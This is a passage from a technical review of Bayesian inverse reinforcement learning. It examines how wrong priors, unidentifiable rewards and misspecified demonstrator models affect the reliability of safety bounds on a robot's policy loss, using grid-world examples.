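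Repeating the detour, even a thousand times, changes nothing because its likelihood is 1 for every s above 0.75. A single different demonstration can greatly narrow the gap between the highest and lowest bounds. If the demonstrator crosses red to avoid nine white cells, s must be less than 9(1 − s), and therefore below 0.9, which reduces the gap from 0.22 to less than 0.03. The five-cell detour reduces it to about 0.005, but raises the bounds slightly because it rules out lower values of s.

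A new demonstration helps only if it rules out part of the remaining range. Seeing the demonstrator take a two-cell detour through white cells to avoid red would add nothing here, since anyone who accepts a three-cell detour would accept a shorter one.

In Brown and Niekum's grid-world experiments, the bounds tightened sharply between one demonstration and nine, but the nine demonstrations started from nine different cells. Nine demonstrations starting from the same corner would probably have tightened the bounds less.

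Varied demonstrations are also hardest to get where they matter most. The observer can put an upper limit on the penalty for red only by seeing the demonstrator accept a red cell. Similarly, a nurse won't jolt a patient just to show how much extra walking is worth doing to avoid a jolt. In the six-cell grid, if the demonstrator always avoids red, the designer has to set the lower end of the reward range, however many routes the observer records.

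### Statistics when the data leave something open

Econometricians have studied this situation for decades. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, points out that a Bayesian analysis of an unidentified model is always possible with a proper prior (one that integrates to one), but that some quantities will have the same distribution before and after seeing the data. In the red-cell example, the demonstration changes the probability that s exceeds 0.75 but not the relative probabilities of values above 0.75. Poirier also warns that an improper prior can lead to an improper posterior. A flat density over all negative red weights would do this in the six-cell grid, so the short route's loss would have no 95% quantile.

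Bayesian intervals also continue to differ from conventional confidence intervals in large samples, as Moon and Schorfheide (2012) show in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*. The Bayesian set of most probable values leaves out part of the range that the data allow, whereas a confidence set extends beyond the edges of that range to allow for sampling error. With the prior 2(1 − s), the most probable 95% of the posterior runs from 0.75 to 0.944. Costs between 0.944 and 1 fit the demonstrations perfectly, but the analyst's bound of 0.78 does not account for them, and more recordings of the same detour would not change that.

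The Bernstein–von Mises theorem therefore gives no assurance that enough data will outweigh the prior in the cases where the prior is hardest to check. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* gives this as a reason to worry more about a misspecified prior in partially identified models than in other models. It uses a class of priors around a benchmark, much like the robust Bayesian methods described earlier.

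### What a demonstrator's mistakes reveal

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and under the softmax model, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, so the frequency of mistakes contains information about the size of reward differences. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between recordings determine the reward function more precisely than unlimited perfect ones. Noisy comparisons reveal how far apart two options are as well as their order, provided that the noise has exactly the assumed form, while perfect comparisons reveal only the order.

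Suppose s is 0.9 and the confidence parameter c is 5. Crossing red loses 0.6 compared with the three-cell detour, so the demonstrator takes the detour with log-odds of 5 × 0.6 = 3, or 95.3% of the time. An observer who watches enough runs learns this frequency precisely, whatever the prior. The observer can then divide the log-odds by c to get the loss.

The observer needs c to do the division. If the observer wrongly assumes that c is 10, the estimated loss converges to 0.3, and with c at 100 it converges to 0.03. More runs only make the observer more confident in the wrong figure.

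An observer who doesn't know c can give it a prior too, such as the gamma prior that Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf used. But the observer can learn only the product of c and the loss from the frequency at this fork. With a uniform prior on s and a gamma prior on c with shape parameter 2 and mean 10, the 0.95 Value at Risk approaches 0.92 as the number of runs grows. Raising the gamma prior's mean to 100 lowers this limit to 0.54, below the true loss of 0.6. The prior on the demonstrator's reliability now plays the role that the prior on rewards played before.

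A different fork can separate s from c. If the same demonstrator can avoid red by walking just one white cell, the detour saves 2s − 1 = 0.8, and the log-odds of taking it are 4. The observer then has two equations, c(4s − 3) = 3 and c(2s − 1) = 4, whose only solution is s = 0.9 and c = 5. This works because the costs have a fixed sum and c is the same at both forks. If c were 6 at the second fork, the log-odds there would be 4.8, and an observer who assumed a single value of c would get s = 0.86 and a loss of 0.45.

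Very reliable demonstrators make mistakes too rarely for those mistakes to be informative in practice. With c at 100 and a loss of 0.6, the demonstrator would cross red less than once in 10²⁵ runs. The absence of mistakes is also weak evidence, because after n flawless runs the likelihood counts against only losses smaller than about ln(n)/c. With c at 100, that threshold is 0.046 after 100 runs and 0.138 after a million.

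Brown and Niekum delete duplicate state-action pairs, which removes any record of how often a demonstrator chose each action. A demonstrator who crosses red in one run out of 20 and another who crosses it in half of their runs leave the same two entries at the fork, one for each action. Repeated runs therefore cannot reduce the prior's influence under any value of c.

A prior can appear to solve the problem by itself. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that a prior can make a parameter identified in the Bayesian sense when it is unidentified in conventional theory, even if the prior doesn't fix the parameter at one value. Suppose there is a large group of demonstrators, each with a different c, and the analyst's prior says that these values average 10. If the prior is right, dividing the group's average log-odds by 10 gives the loss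 exactly. If the true average is 5, the analyst becomes certain of a figure that is half the true loss and can't detect the error from the demonstrations.

### Rewards that no behaviour can separate

Identifiability theory asks what would remain open if the observer knew the demonstrator's policy perfectly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answer this for a demonstrator who maximises return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The size of the bonus, λ, plays the role of 1/c, and the resulting policy is again a softmax, though over Q-values that allow for future randomness. They prove that for any policy π that gives every action some probability, and for any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward function that produces π and has v as its value function:

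reward(x, a) = λ log π(a | x) + v(x) − γ × (expected v at the next state).

(Here x denotes the state, because s denotes the cost of red.) The observer knows π but has no information about v, so every choice of v gives another reward function with the same likelihood.

Suppose a demonstrator at some cell moves up 80% of the time and right 20% of the time, with λ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. Setting v to zero everywhere gives rewards of −0.04 for "up" and −0.32 for "right". Raising v by 1 at the cell on the right lowers the reward for moving right to −1.22 and raises the reward for every move out of that cell by 1. The demonstrator's behaviour is the same in both cases, so an observer cannot tell a small penalty from a large one that a later reward offsets.

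With six states and four actions, there are 24 rewards to find. The policy provides only 18 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state sum to one. The remaining six unknowns correspond to the six values of v. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly treat v as constant, which amounts to assuming a short-sighted demonstrator. The single answer these methods return therefore depends partly on that assumption.

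Restricting the form of the reward function can close much of the gap. If the reward is a weighted sum of eight features, only eight weights are unknown, and most of the alternatives in the formula are ruled out. The list of features then acts as a very strong prior, because it gives zero probability to any reward function that isn't a weighted sum of those features.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two levels of identifiability. A model is weakly identifiable if behaviour determines the differences in total reward between runs from the same starting state, and strongly identifiable if it determines the reward of every action in every state, up to a constant. For the kind of demonstrator that Cao and colleagues study, weak identifiability always holds when actions have deterministic outcomes and there is one starting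 state. Strong identifiability also requires the possible runs to be varied enough to recover the individual rewards from the totals.

When outcomes are random, even the weak form can fail. Kim and colleagues describe an agent whose actions don't affect where it goes next. The agent acts at random whether one state is worth 10 more than the others or the same. This ambiguity is harmless for a safety bound in that environment, because all policies do equally well. It would become harmful if the agent moved to an environment where its actions did affect where it went next.

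### The same building and a new one

The six-cell grid allows a similar exercise if the designer lets each cell have its own reward. Every move changes the robot's distance from the start by one, so the cells alternate like the squares of a chessboard. Starting from the reward function with red at −0.5, the designer can subtract 1 from the red cell and the two top corners, add 0.9 to the start and the top middle cell, and leave the goal at 1. This triples the penalty for red, but the short route still returns 0.36 and the detour still returns 0.656.

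This is an instance of potential shaping, the change that Rawat and Rust describe. The potential, a function of the state, is 1 here for the red cell and the top corners and 0 elsewhere. Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* why behaviour doesn't change. Summing the added terms along a run cancels nearly all of them, leaving only the potentials of the first and last states, and discounting makes the last one negligible in a long run. They use this to speed up their search for reward functions by mapping all those with the same likelihood to a single point.

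The cancellation also matters for safety bounds. Shaping changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the policy loss, which is the gap between the best policy's return and the robot's, stays the same. The short route loses 0.296 under both reward functions above, so although demonstrations never change the prior's odds between them, those odds don't affect the bound in this building.

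Skalse and colleagues show that if the demonstrator follows the softmax model with a known confidence parameter, unlimited demonstrations determine the reward up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the action's average reward. Neither change affects policy loss in the same environment, so under these conditions the demonstrations eventually outweigh the prior, at least for policy loss, which is what the bound concerns. They do not if the demonstrator always acts optimally, because the demonstrations then can't rule out any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal, including a change in its magnitude.

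Suppose the robot then moves to a building that is identical except for a one-way ramp from the start to the top middle cell. Under the original reward function, the best route takes the ramp and reaches the goal in three steps, for a return of 0.729, which is 0.369 more than the short route. Under the shaped reward function, the ramp links two cells that each carry a bonus of 0.9, and the best policy is to circle forever through the start, the top middle and the top left, for a return of 3.32, which is 2.96 more than the short route. The demonstrations from the old building fit both reward functions equally well, so the choice between a loss of 0.369 and a loss of 2.96 for the short route depends on the prior. A designer can rule out the shaped reward function only by using domain knowledge, such as being sure that all white cells are alike.

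A change in transition probabilities can be just as misleading. Suppose a move ends on dry floor 70% of the time and on wet floor 30% of the time. Rewards of 0 for dry and −1 for wet average −0.3, and so do rewards of −0.6 for dry and 0.4 for wet. A demonstrator therefore behaves the same way whether wet floor is bad or good. If the floor in a new building is slipperier and the move ends on wet floor 60% of the time, the averages become −0.6 and 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities differ, a reward function that fits the old environment perfectly can give any average reward in the new one. Their theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state. If a reward depends only on the present state and action, this ambiguity disappears, though the ambiguity from potential shaping remains.

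### Demonstrations from several environments

Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators with the same reward function usually suffice to identify it up to a constant, if they act in sufficiently different environments or discount the future at sufficiently different rates. For example, with six states, the demonstrators' two unknown value functions have 12 unknowns in total. The reward must be the same for both demonstrators at each of the 24 state-action pairs, which gives 24 equations.

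Their proof treats λ as known, just as the earlier calculations treated c as known. Amin and Singh's result for flawless demonstrators needs no such parameter, but it does not determine the scale of the rewards. In practice, if the two environments are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward, so two similar wards would help much less than the number of equations suggests.

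*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same question, and singles out the case of two experts who act in one environment with different discount factors. A patient and an impatient demonstrator would then serve the same purpose as two buildings, provided the observer knows how patient each of them is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines the case where the observer does not know this. In a toy task with two experts, every pair of discount factors that the researchers tried had its own reward function, unique up to a constant, that reproduced the experts' behaviour, so the behaviour did not show which pair was right. About 40% of these reward functions transferred poorly to new tasks. In the complete version of each test domain, only the true discount factors fitted, so more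 varied experts can remove this ambiguity too.

Varied demonstrations can sometimes be collected in the same building. In the red-cell example, Bajgar and colleagues' method of choosing the next starting state would place the demonstrator where the detour is about six white cells long, near the middle of the range not yet ruled out, instead of recording the three-cell detour again.

### When the demonstrator's rationality is unknown

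All these results assume a model that links rewards to behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine what an observer can infer without one. They represent a person as a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy perfectly still has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

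Behaviour alone cannot identify the reward function when the planner is unknown. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, such as one that ignores rewards and always produces the same policy. Earlier work by Everitt and co-authors implies that whatever policy the robot adopts, some reward function compatible with the behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible loss. Observing more environments doesn't help, since the unknown planner can account for behaviour in all of them.

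The natural reply is to use a prior that favours simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together, and show that three absurd explanations are about as short as any can be:

- The person has no preferences and just follows the policy.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions in the policy, and takes them.
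- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always does the opposite of what they want.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to spell out human biases in detail. Irrelevant numbers, for example, affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would need the size of each effect. Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives an explanation of nearly the same length as the sensible one, in which the person wants the opposite of everything they seem to want. This part of the argument is less secure than the first, because program length depends on the programming language and the claim that sensible explanations are long is a conjecture. The support offered for that conjecture is psychological evidence and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

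They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people want or how they err that observing behaviour can't supply. A softmax with positive c is one such assumption, and it rules out something nobody seriously proposes, that nurses are trying to injure their patients. The practical danger comes from smaller departures from the model that recur in every demonstration.

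An observer can mistake a habit for a preference. Suppose red and white cells cost the same, but a demonstrator avoids red 95.3% of the time out of habit, however long the detour is. The log-odds of avoiding red are then 3 at every fork. The softmax model fits this perfectly with s = 1 and c = 3, because with s = 1 white cells cost nothing and every detour saves exactly 1. The observer concludes that the demonstrator cares only about avoiding red. A robot that copies the three-cell detour then gets a bound close to 0 on its loss, while its true loss is 3 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. Varied demonstrations make the observer more certain of the wrong conclusion, so asking the demonstrator why they avoid red would help more than recording another route.

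## How often the bounds hold when the prior is wrong

By definition, a 0.95 Value at Risk leaves 5% of the posterior above it. Coverage is how often the bound lies above the true policy loss, and it can differ widely from 95%. An analyst can compute a posterior probability from a single set of demonstrations, but measuring coverage takes many tasks, or many repetitions of one task, with a known true reward function.

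### Coverage on average and coverage for one reward function

Suppose a simulator runs millions of times, each time drawing a reward function from the prior and generating demonstrations from it with the assumed likelihood. An analyst who sees only the demonstrations computes the bound, which is the 0.95 quantile of the loss under the posterior. Among runs that produce the same demonstrations, the true reward functions are distributed according to the posterior, so at most 5% of them give a loss above the bound. This holds for every set of demonstrations, so the bound fails in at most 5% of all runs.

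*Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets* (2026) calls this average the expected coverage and estimates it from 4,096 simulated cases, drawing the unknown quantities and the data together each time. *Objective priors for the bivariate normal model* (2008) uses a stricter measure, fixing the unknown quantities at particular values and averaging only over the data. A method with 95% expected coverage can still fail every time for some of those values.

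For example, the observer who was nearly sure that red flooring was safe gets a bound of 0.30 whether the demonstrator moves "up" or "right". The bound holds if red is harmless or a nuisance, so its expected coverage under the observer's own prior is 99%. If red is a hazard, the loss is 1.65 and the coverage is zero. If red flooring is actually hazardous in one building in ten, the bound fails 10% of the time.

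In the example with one red cell and three white ones, the prior is continuous. After a flawless demonstrator takes the three-cell detour, the uniform prior's bound is 0.95, and it fails if the red penalty s is above 0.9875. The failure rate depends on how s varies between tasks.

- If s is uniform, 5% of the tasks with a detour have s above 0.9875.
- If s has the density 2(1 − s), the probability of exceeding x is (1 − x)². Dividing 0.0125² by 0.25² gives a failure rate of 0.25%.
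- If s follows Beta(½, ½), the probability of exceeding x is (2/π) arccos √x. This is 0.333 at 0.75 and 0.071 at 0.9875, so the failure rate is 21%.

The table gives the corresponding rates for all three bounds.

| Prior behind the bound | Bound | Failures if s is uniform | Failures under 2(1 − s) | Failures under Beta(½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(1 − s) | 0.78 | 22% | 5% | 46% |
| Uniform | 0.95 | 5% | 0.25% | 21% |
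| Beta(½, ½) | 0.997 | 0.3% | Under 0.001% | 5% |

The uniform prior is riskier than one of the other two priors and safer than the other. Its bound is too conservative if most red cells have mild penalties, and fails at four times its stated rate if penalties tend to be extreme. For any single value of s, the coverage is either 100% or 0%, because a flawless demonstrator produces the same demonstration every time.

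Coverage doesn't measure how far a bound falls below the true loss when it fails. No loss in this example can exceed 1, so the uniform prior's bound is never more than 0.05 too low, while the bound from 2(1 − s) can be 0.22 too low. The bound of 0.30 in the six-cell grid can be 1.35 too low.

A well-chosen second demonstration removes most of the error caused by a wrong prior. If the demonstrator also crosses red to avoid nine white cells, s must lie between 0.75 and 0.9. The uniform prior's bound then fails in 6% of these tasks when s follows Beta(½, ½) and in 3% when s has density 2(1 − s).

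### What the 2018 accuracy figure measured

Brown and Niekum found their 0.95 bound accurate in 98% of 200 grid worlds. But they drew the true feature weights from the prior, so the test could not show any harm from a wrong prior.

If the prior and likelihood are right, the true loss and the roughly 495 sampled losses all come from the same posterior, so the true loss is equally likely to take any rank among the 496. The algorithm returns the 478th smallest sampled loss as its bound, which should therefore hold in 478/496 = 96.4% of worlds, or fail in about seven of 200. The observed accuracy of 98% means four failures, and the difference is well within chance. Ties can also raise the accuracy, because a bound of zero on a loss of zero counts as accurate. For the 0.99 bound, the same calculation gives less than one expected failure in 200 worlds, and there were none.

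The result is still useful as a check on the program. It suggests that the Markov chain ran long enough, that deleting duplicate state-action pairs did little harm in these worlds, and that a softmax with c = 100 approximated a flawless demonstrator well enough. A problem with any of these could have lowered the accuracy even with the right prior.

Accuracy fell in the test of altered policies with a single demonstration. A wrong prior cannot explain the drop, because the test again used random weights. Accuracy probably fell because each policy was made by inserting suboptimal actions into the best policy for the true reward function. The choice of policy therefore depended on the true reward in a way that the analyst's posterior could not take into account.

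The guarantee of 95% average coverage requires that the policy carry no information about the true reward beyond what the demonstrations provide. A policy learned only from the demonstrations meets this condition, but one that someone has tampered with using knowledge of what the demonstrator dislikes does not. The effect was smaller with nine demonstrations, which narrowed the posterior.

### When the demonstrator model is wrong

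Brown and Niekum did test a wrong likelihood, using the demonstrator who acted at random a fifth of the time. Raising c tightened the bounds, but at c = 50 they were often below the true loss. With c up to 10, they were accurate and still tighter than the worst-case bound from feature counts.

The choice of c matters so much because it determines how strongly a single wrong action counts against the true reward function. In a cell with four actions, one of them best, this demonstrator picks the best action 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, so a demonstration of 100 steps contains about 15 wrong actions. The best action is 17 times as likely as any other. Suppose a particular wrong action gives up 0.5 in expected return under the true reward function. The softmax model predicts that the best action is exp(0.5c) times as likely as that one, which is 148 times at c = 10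 and about 72 billion times at c = 50. At c = 50, one such slip is nearly impossible under the true reward function, so the posterior moves to reward functions under which the action was sensible.

More demonstrations can make this problem worse because each recorded choice adds another likelihood factor to the posterior, though they often reduce the effect of a wrong prior.

Bajgar and colleagues also varied the confidence parameter, in an appendix to their 2026 paper. They simulated four demonstrators, from nearly random to nearly optimal, and fitted each with all four values of the parameter. Over 30 repetitions, they measured the probability the learner assigned to the truly best action. With little data, the learner did best when it underestimated the demonstrator's reliability. They conclude that slightly underestimating reliability is better than overestimating it.

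A low c did better in both experiments, but it does not guarantee a cautious bound. In Choi and Kim's five-state chain, the uniform prior's bound at c = 0 was 0.71, below the true loss of 1.14. Lowering c makes the bound depend more on the prior, which helps only if the prior is wide enough in the relevant parts of reward space.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how far a small error in the demonstrator model can mislead the learner. They show that for any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any permitted error, however small, there is a demonstrator whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. This demonstrator's behaviour stays within the permitted error of the model in every state, and the recorded actions are its most likely ones. The squared error in the learner's reward parameters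 exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidates. Hong and colleagues think this case is unlikely to arise in practice, because the construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the recorded actions.

The positive result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, for both the real demonstrator and the model. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average divergence between the model and the demonstrator. In grid worlds and a lunar lander game, including tests with human data, small model errors did not cause large reward errors.

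Hong and colleagues used a single best estimate of the reward function rather than a posterior, and they assumed that the data identify the reward function. Their reassuring result therefore covers the best estimate but not the uncertainty around it, and only in problems where the prior matters least. They also chose not to bound policy performance in new environments, because in some environments a small error in the reward causes a large loss.

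### A robot that decides when it has seen enough

Under the stopping rule of Trinh and colleagues, the robot stops asking for demonstrations once the bound falls below the user's threshold, so a wrong bound can make it stop too early. They used a uniform prior over a sphere of feature weights and did not vary it in any experiment.

If the prior and likelihood are right, checking the bound after every demonstration does no harm on average. Whenever the robot stops, the posterior probability that its loss exceeds the threshold is at most 5%, apart from sampling error, so it stops too early in at most 5% of tasks. If the prior is wrong, this guarantee no longer holds, and repeated checking may let the robot stop on a lucky result.

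Suppose a robot in the red-cell example may stop once its bound is below 0.8. With the prior 2(1 − s), its bound after one detour is 0.78, so it stops. Among the tasks where this happens, the loss exceeds 0.8 in 20% if s is actually uniform and in 43% if s follows Beta(½, ½). With a uniform prior, the bound after the same detour is 0.95, so the robot keeps asking.

Trinh and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 in two discrete and two continuous tasks. They scored the robot's decisions with the F1 score, which combines stopping too early with failing to stop when the policy is already good enough. The score was close to 1.00 in the discrete tasks, but it slightly understates how often the robot stops too early. A robot that stopped correctly in 95 tasks and too early in 5 would score 0.97. The rate of stopping too early is more relevant, and they report it in an experiment with imperfect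 demonstrations. It stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, then rose faster than the overall error rate.

In a study with 11 people, demonstrations were suboptimal 14% of the time in a grid world and 8% in a driving task. With a loss threshold of 0.3, the robot needed demonstrations in only 22% of the states in the grid world and 25% in the driving task. Participants rated the resulting policies 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5, higher than the policies from two simpler stopping rules, but the differences were not significant. The ratings don't measure how often the true loss was above the threshold.

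Participants in the driving task wrote their own reward functions, so this is one of the few studies whose reward functions were not randomly generated. Trinh and colleagues gave them an example with weights of 1, 2 and 3 for the three lanes, −10 for collisions and −5 for a dirt patch. After scaling to unit length, the collision weight is −0.85. A collision weight at least that negative has a probability of only 1.6% under the uniform prior on the sphere. The example was an illustration, not a measurement of what people want, but it reflects an ordinary view of driving that has low probability under the prior.

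### Calibration with a matching prior

The calibration tests that Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026 used the same Gaussian prior that had generated the rewards, and gave the learner the same confidence parameter that had generated the demonstrations. Their 90% intervals had 90.1% coverage, which is evidence that the approximation is accurate but not evidence about other priors. The older method AVRIL reached only 52.1% under the same conditions, so a poor approximation can greatly reduce coverage even when the prior is right.

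The simulation contains one small mismatch between the prior and the true rewards. After drawing the rewards, Bajgar and colleagues made a random 10% of cells terminal, meaning that a run ends there, and then did the same for the 10% of cells with the highest rewards. About 19% of cells are therefore terminal, and more than half of those were chosen for their high rewards. The learner knows which cells are terminal but gives them the same prior as the rest.

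Before any demonstrations, a 90% interval from this prior contains the true reward in 90% of all cells, but in only about 71% of the terminal cells, compared with 94% of the others. A prior can therefore be right on average over a building but wrong about its goals, which have a large effect on policy loss. Demonstrations would correct some of this error, but five runs of five steps can visit at most 25 of the 64 cells.

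### Expected reward and tail quantiles

Some results on wrong priors are more encouraging. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown average rewards. The agent uses Thompson sampling: at each step, it draws one set of average rewards from its posterior and takes the action that is best under that draw. They prove that using a wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

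2H²εB

where H is the number of steps and B is the largest possible difference between the actions' average rewards. The prior error ε is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event.

With ten steps, B = 1 and ε = 0.001, the wrong prior reduces the total reward by at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. With ε = 0.05, the limit on the loss is 10, which is the entire possible reward, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The loss grows gradually with ε, but the guarantee is useful only for small errors or short tasks.

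A similar argument applies to average coverage. If only the prior is wrong, the bound's failure rate over all tasks can rise by at most ε. In the red-cell example, ε is 0.21, the distance between the uniform distribution and Beta(½, ½). The failure rate over all tasks, including those in which the demonstrator crosses red and the robot loses nothing, rises from 1.25% to 7.1%. The increase is smaller than the limit, but the new rate is nearly six times the original. When the permitted failure rate is 5% or 1%, a prior error that barely changes the expected reward can multiply the number of failures.

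A small change in the prior can make the bound jump. Suppose the observer who gave the hazard a prior weight of 1% had moved another 1.6% of the total prior weight to it. The short route's expected loss after one move "up" would then be 0.25 instead of 0.20, while its 0.95 Value at Risk would be 1.65 instead of 0.30. The expected loss changes smoothly because it weights each outcome by its probability, but Value at Risk is a quantile, so it can jump from one outcome to the next when the probability of a larger loss crosses 5%.

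Simchowitz and colleagues also consider a version of Thompson sampling that makes k draws and takes the action with the highest value in any of them. This agent acts on the upper tail of its posterior, and the bound on its loss grows in proportion to k. They prove that for some priors the loss itself grows this way when there are many more actions than steps. With 500 draws, about as many as Brown and Niekum use, and ten steps, the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 0.0001. Learning a prior that accurately would take a great many earlier tasks, because the number needed grows with 1/ε² in their analysis.

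Experiments that measure only returns can give a misleading picture of safety. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) examines Bayesian agents that observe their rewards and have a prior over the weights of a neural network. Most such agents use a Gaussian prior, but the weights of networks trained on 18 tasks had heavier tails and fitted a Laplacian much better. Switching to a Laplacian prior raised returns significantly, even with the other settings tuned for the Gaussian. A prior fitted to networks from other tasks raised returns further, which supports the case for learning priors from related tasks.

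Higher returns need not mean a more accurate posterior. Returns also rose when van der Vaart and colleagues deliberately made the posterior too narrow by raising its density to the power 1/T, with T below 1. Agents with smaller T performed better, although better priors reduced this advantage. The researchers also replaced the usual Gaussian likelihood, which their statistical tests had rejected in every environment, with one fitted to the observed errors. The agents then did much worse, probably because the new likelihood was hard to optimise.

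The same narrowing would be dangerous in a safety bound. In the red-cell example, if the prior 2(1 − s) is exactly right and the analyst sharpens the posterior with T = ½, the bound after one detour falls from 0.78 to 0.63 and its failure rate rises from 5% to 14%.

### Priors chosen for their coverage

Probability-matching priors are designed to give the right coverage for each fixed value of the unknown, without assuming that tasks come from the prior. *Objective Priors* (2011) defines them by requiring that the posterior's 1 − α quantile lies above the true value with probability 1 − α, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of observations n grows. The error is of order 1/n for a first-order matching prior and 1/n^(3/2) for a second-order one. With a single unknown, the Jeffreys prior is first-order matching. With several unknowns, the analyst has to solve differential equations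 to find a matching prior, as *Probability matching priors for some parameters of the bivariate normal distribution* (2008) explains.

The standard example is estimating a mean from n normal measurements with variance 1. With a flat prior, the posterior's 95% quantile is the sample average plus 1.645/√n. This lies above the true mean in exactly 95% of repetitions, whatever the true mean is. *Coherent frequentism* (2009) notes that such exact matching is limited to location models, in which changing the unknown shifts the distribution of the data. A softmax choice is not a location model, so a matching prior would give only approximate coverage.

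The approximation can be poor where the stakes are high. In the six-cell grid with c at 5, the Jeffreys prior gave a bound of 1.29 after one move "up". If the demonstrator goes up at the start of every run, the bound rises to 1.643 after seven runs and 1.669 after eight. If red is a hazard, the true loss is 1.646 and the demonstrator goes up more than 99.9% of the time, so the bound covers the true loss 0% of the time with seven runs and 99.8% with eight. The 95% describes coverage averaged over nearby values of the loss.

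If the demonstrator is flawless, a prior can provide 95% coverage for every reward function only if its bound covers every possible loss. Each prior gives one fixed bound after the three-cell detour, so a smaller bound always fails for some reward functions. In the red-cell example, a prior is safe for every s only if its posterior puts more than 5% probability on s = 1. The bound is then 1, which is also the worst-case bound over the feasible set.

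*Existence of matching priors on compact spaces* (2020) is relevant because normalised feature weights lie in a closed and bounded set. It searches by computer for approximately matching priors in models with one to five yes-or-no trials. In one model, the search recovered the weights of an exact matching prior on four points to two digits. Such a prior is chosen to give the right coverage and does not represent anyone's beliefs about a demonstrator. The paper does not prove that its estimated priors are close to true matching priors, and its examples are much smaller than a grid world with eight feature weights.

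### Checking a bound by simulation

Simulation-based calibration needs no special prior. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) introduced the procedure. It would apply to policy loss as follows.

1. Draw a reward function from the prior.
2. Simulate demonstrations from it.
3. Draw samples from the posterior given those demonstrations.
4. Calculate the policy loss under the true reward function and under every sample, and record how many sampled losses are smaller than the true one.
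5. Repeat many times and plot the recorded ranks.

If the program is correct and the analyst breaks ties at random, every rank is equally likely. Brown and Niekum's accuracy test checks one point of this plot. The whole plot would also show when bounds are too loose, because the true loss would then rank high too rarely.

According to *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025), the procedure works for any single number calculated from the unknowns. It can therefore test policy loss directly. Testing only the feature weights would be less informative, since a small error in every weight can add up to a large error in the loss. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024) develops a similar check for quantities that analysts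 calculate after fitting a model.

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) found, in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, that a program could pass earlier versions of simulation-based calibration by ignoring the data and returning the prior, because the true value and the samples would still come from the same distribution. They fix this by also ranking quantities that depend on the data, and recommend the likelihood of the observed data in particular. The loss of a policy learned from the demonstrations also depends on the data, so ranking it could catch some errors that ranking a fixed policy's loss would miss.

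Passing the check shows only that the computation is right for the assumed prior and likelihood. Testing the effect of a wrong prior requires the simulator and the analyst to use different priors. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) describes this kind of test for regression models, generating data from one model, fitting another, and measuring how uneven the ranks become. In the red-cell example, suppose the simulator uses Beta(½, ½), the analyst uses a uniform prior, and both consider only tasks with a detour. The highest 5% of the ranks would then contain 21% of the true losses, and the lowest 5% would contain 2.8%. In 200 such tasks, about 43 true losses would be above the bound instead of the expected 10.
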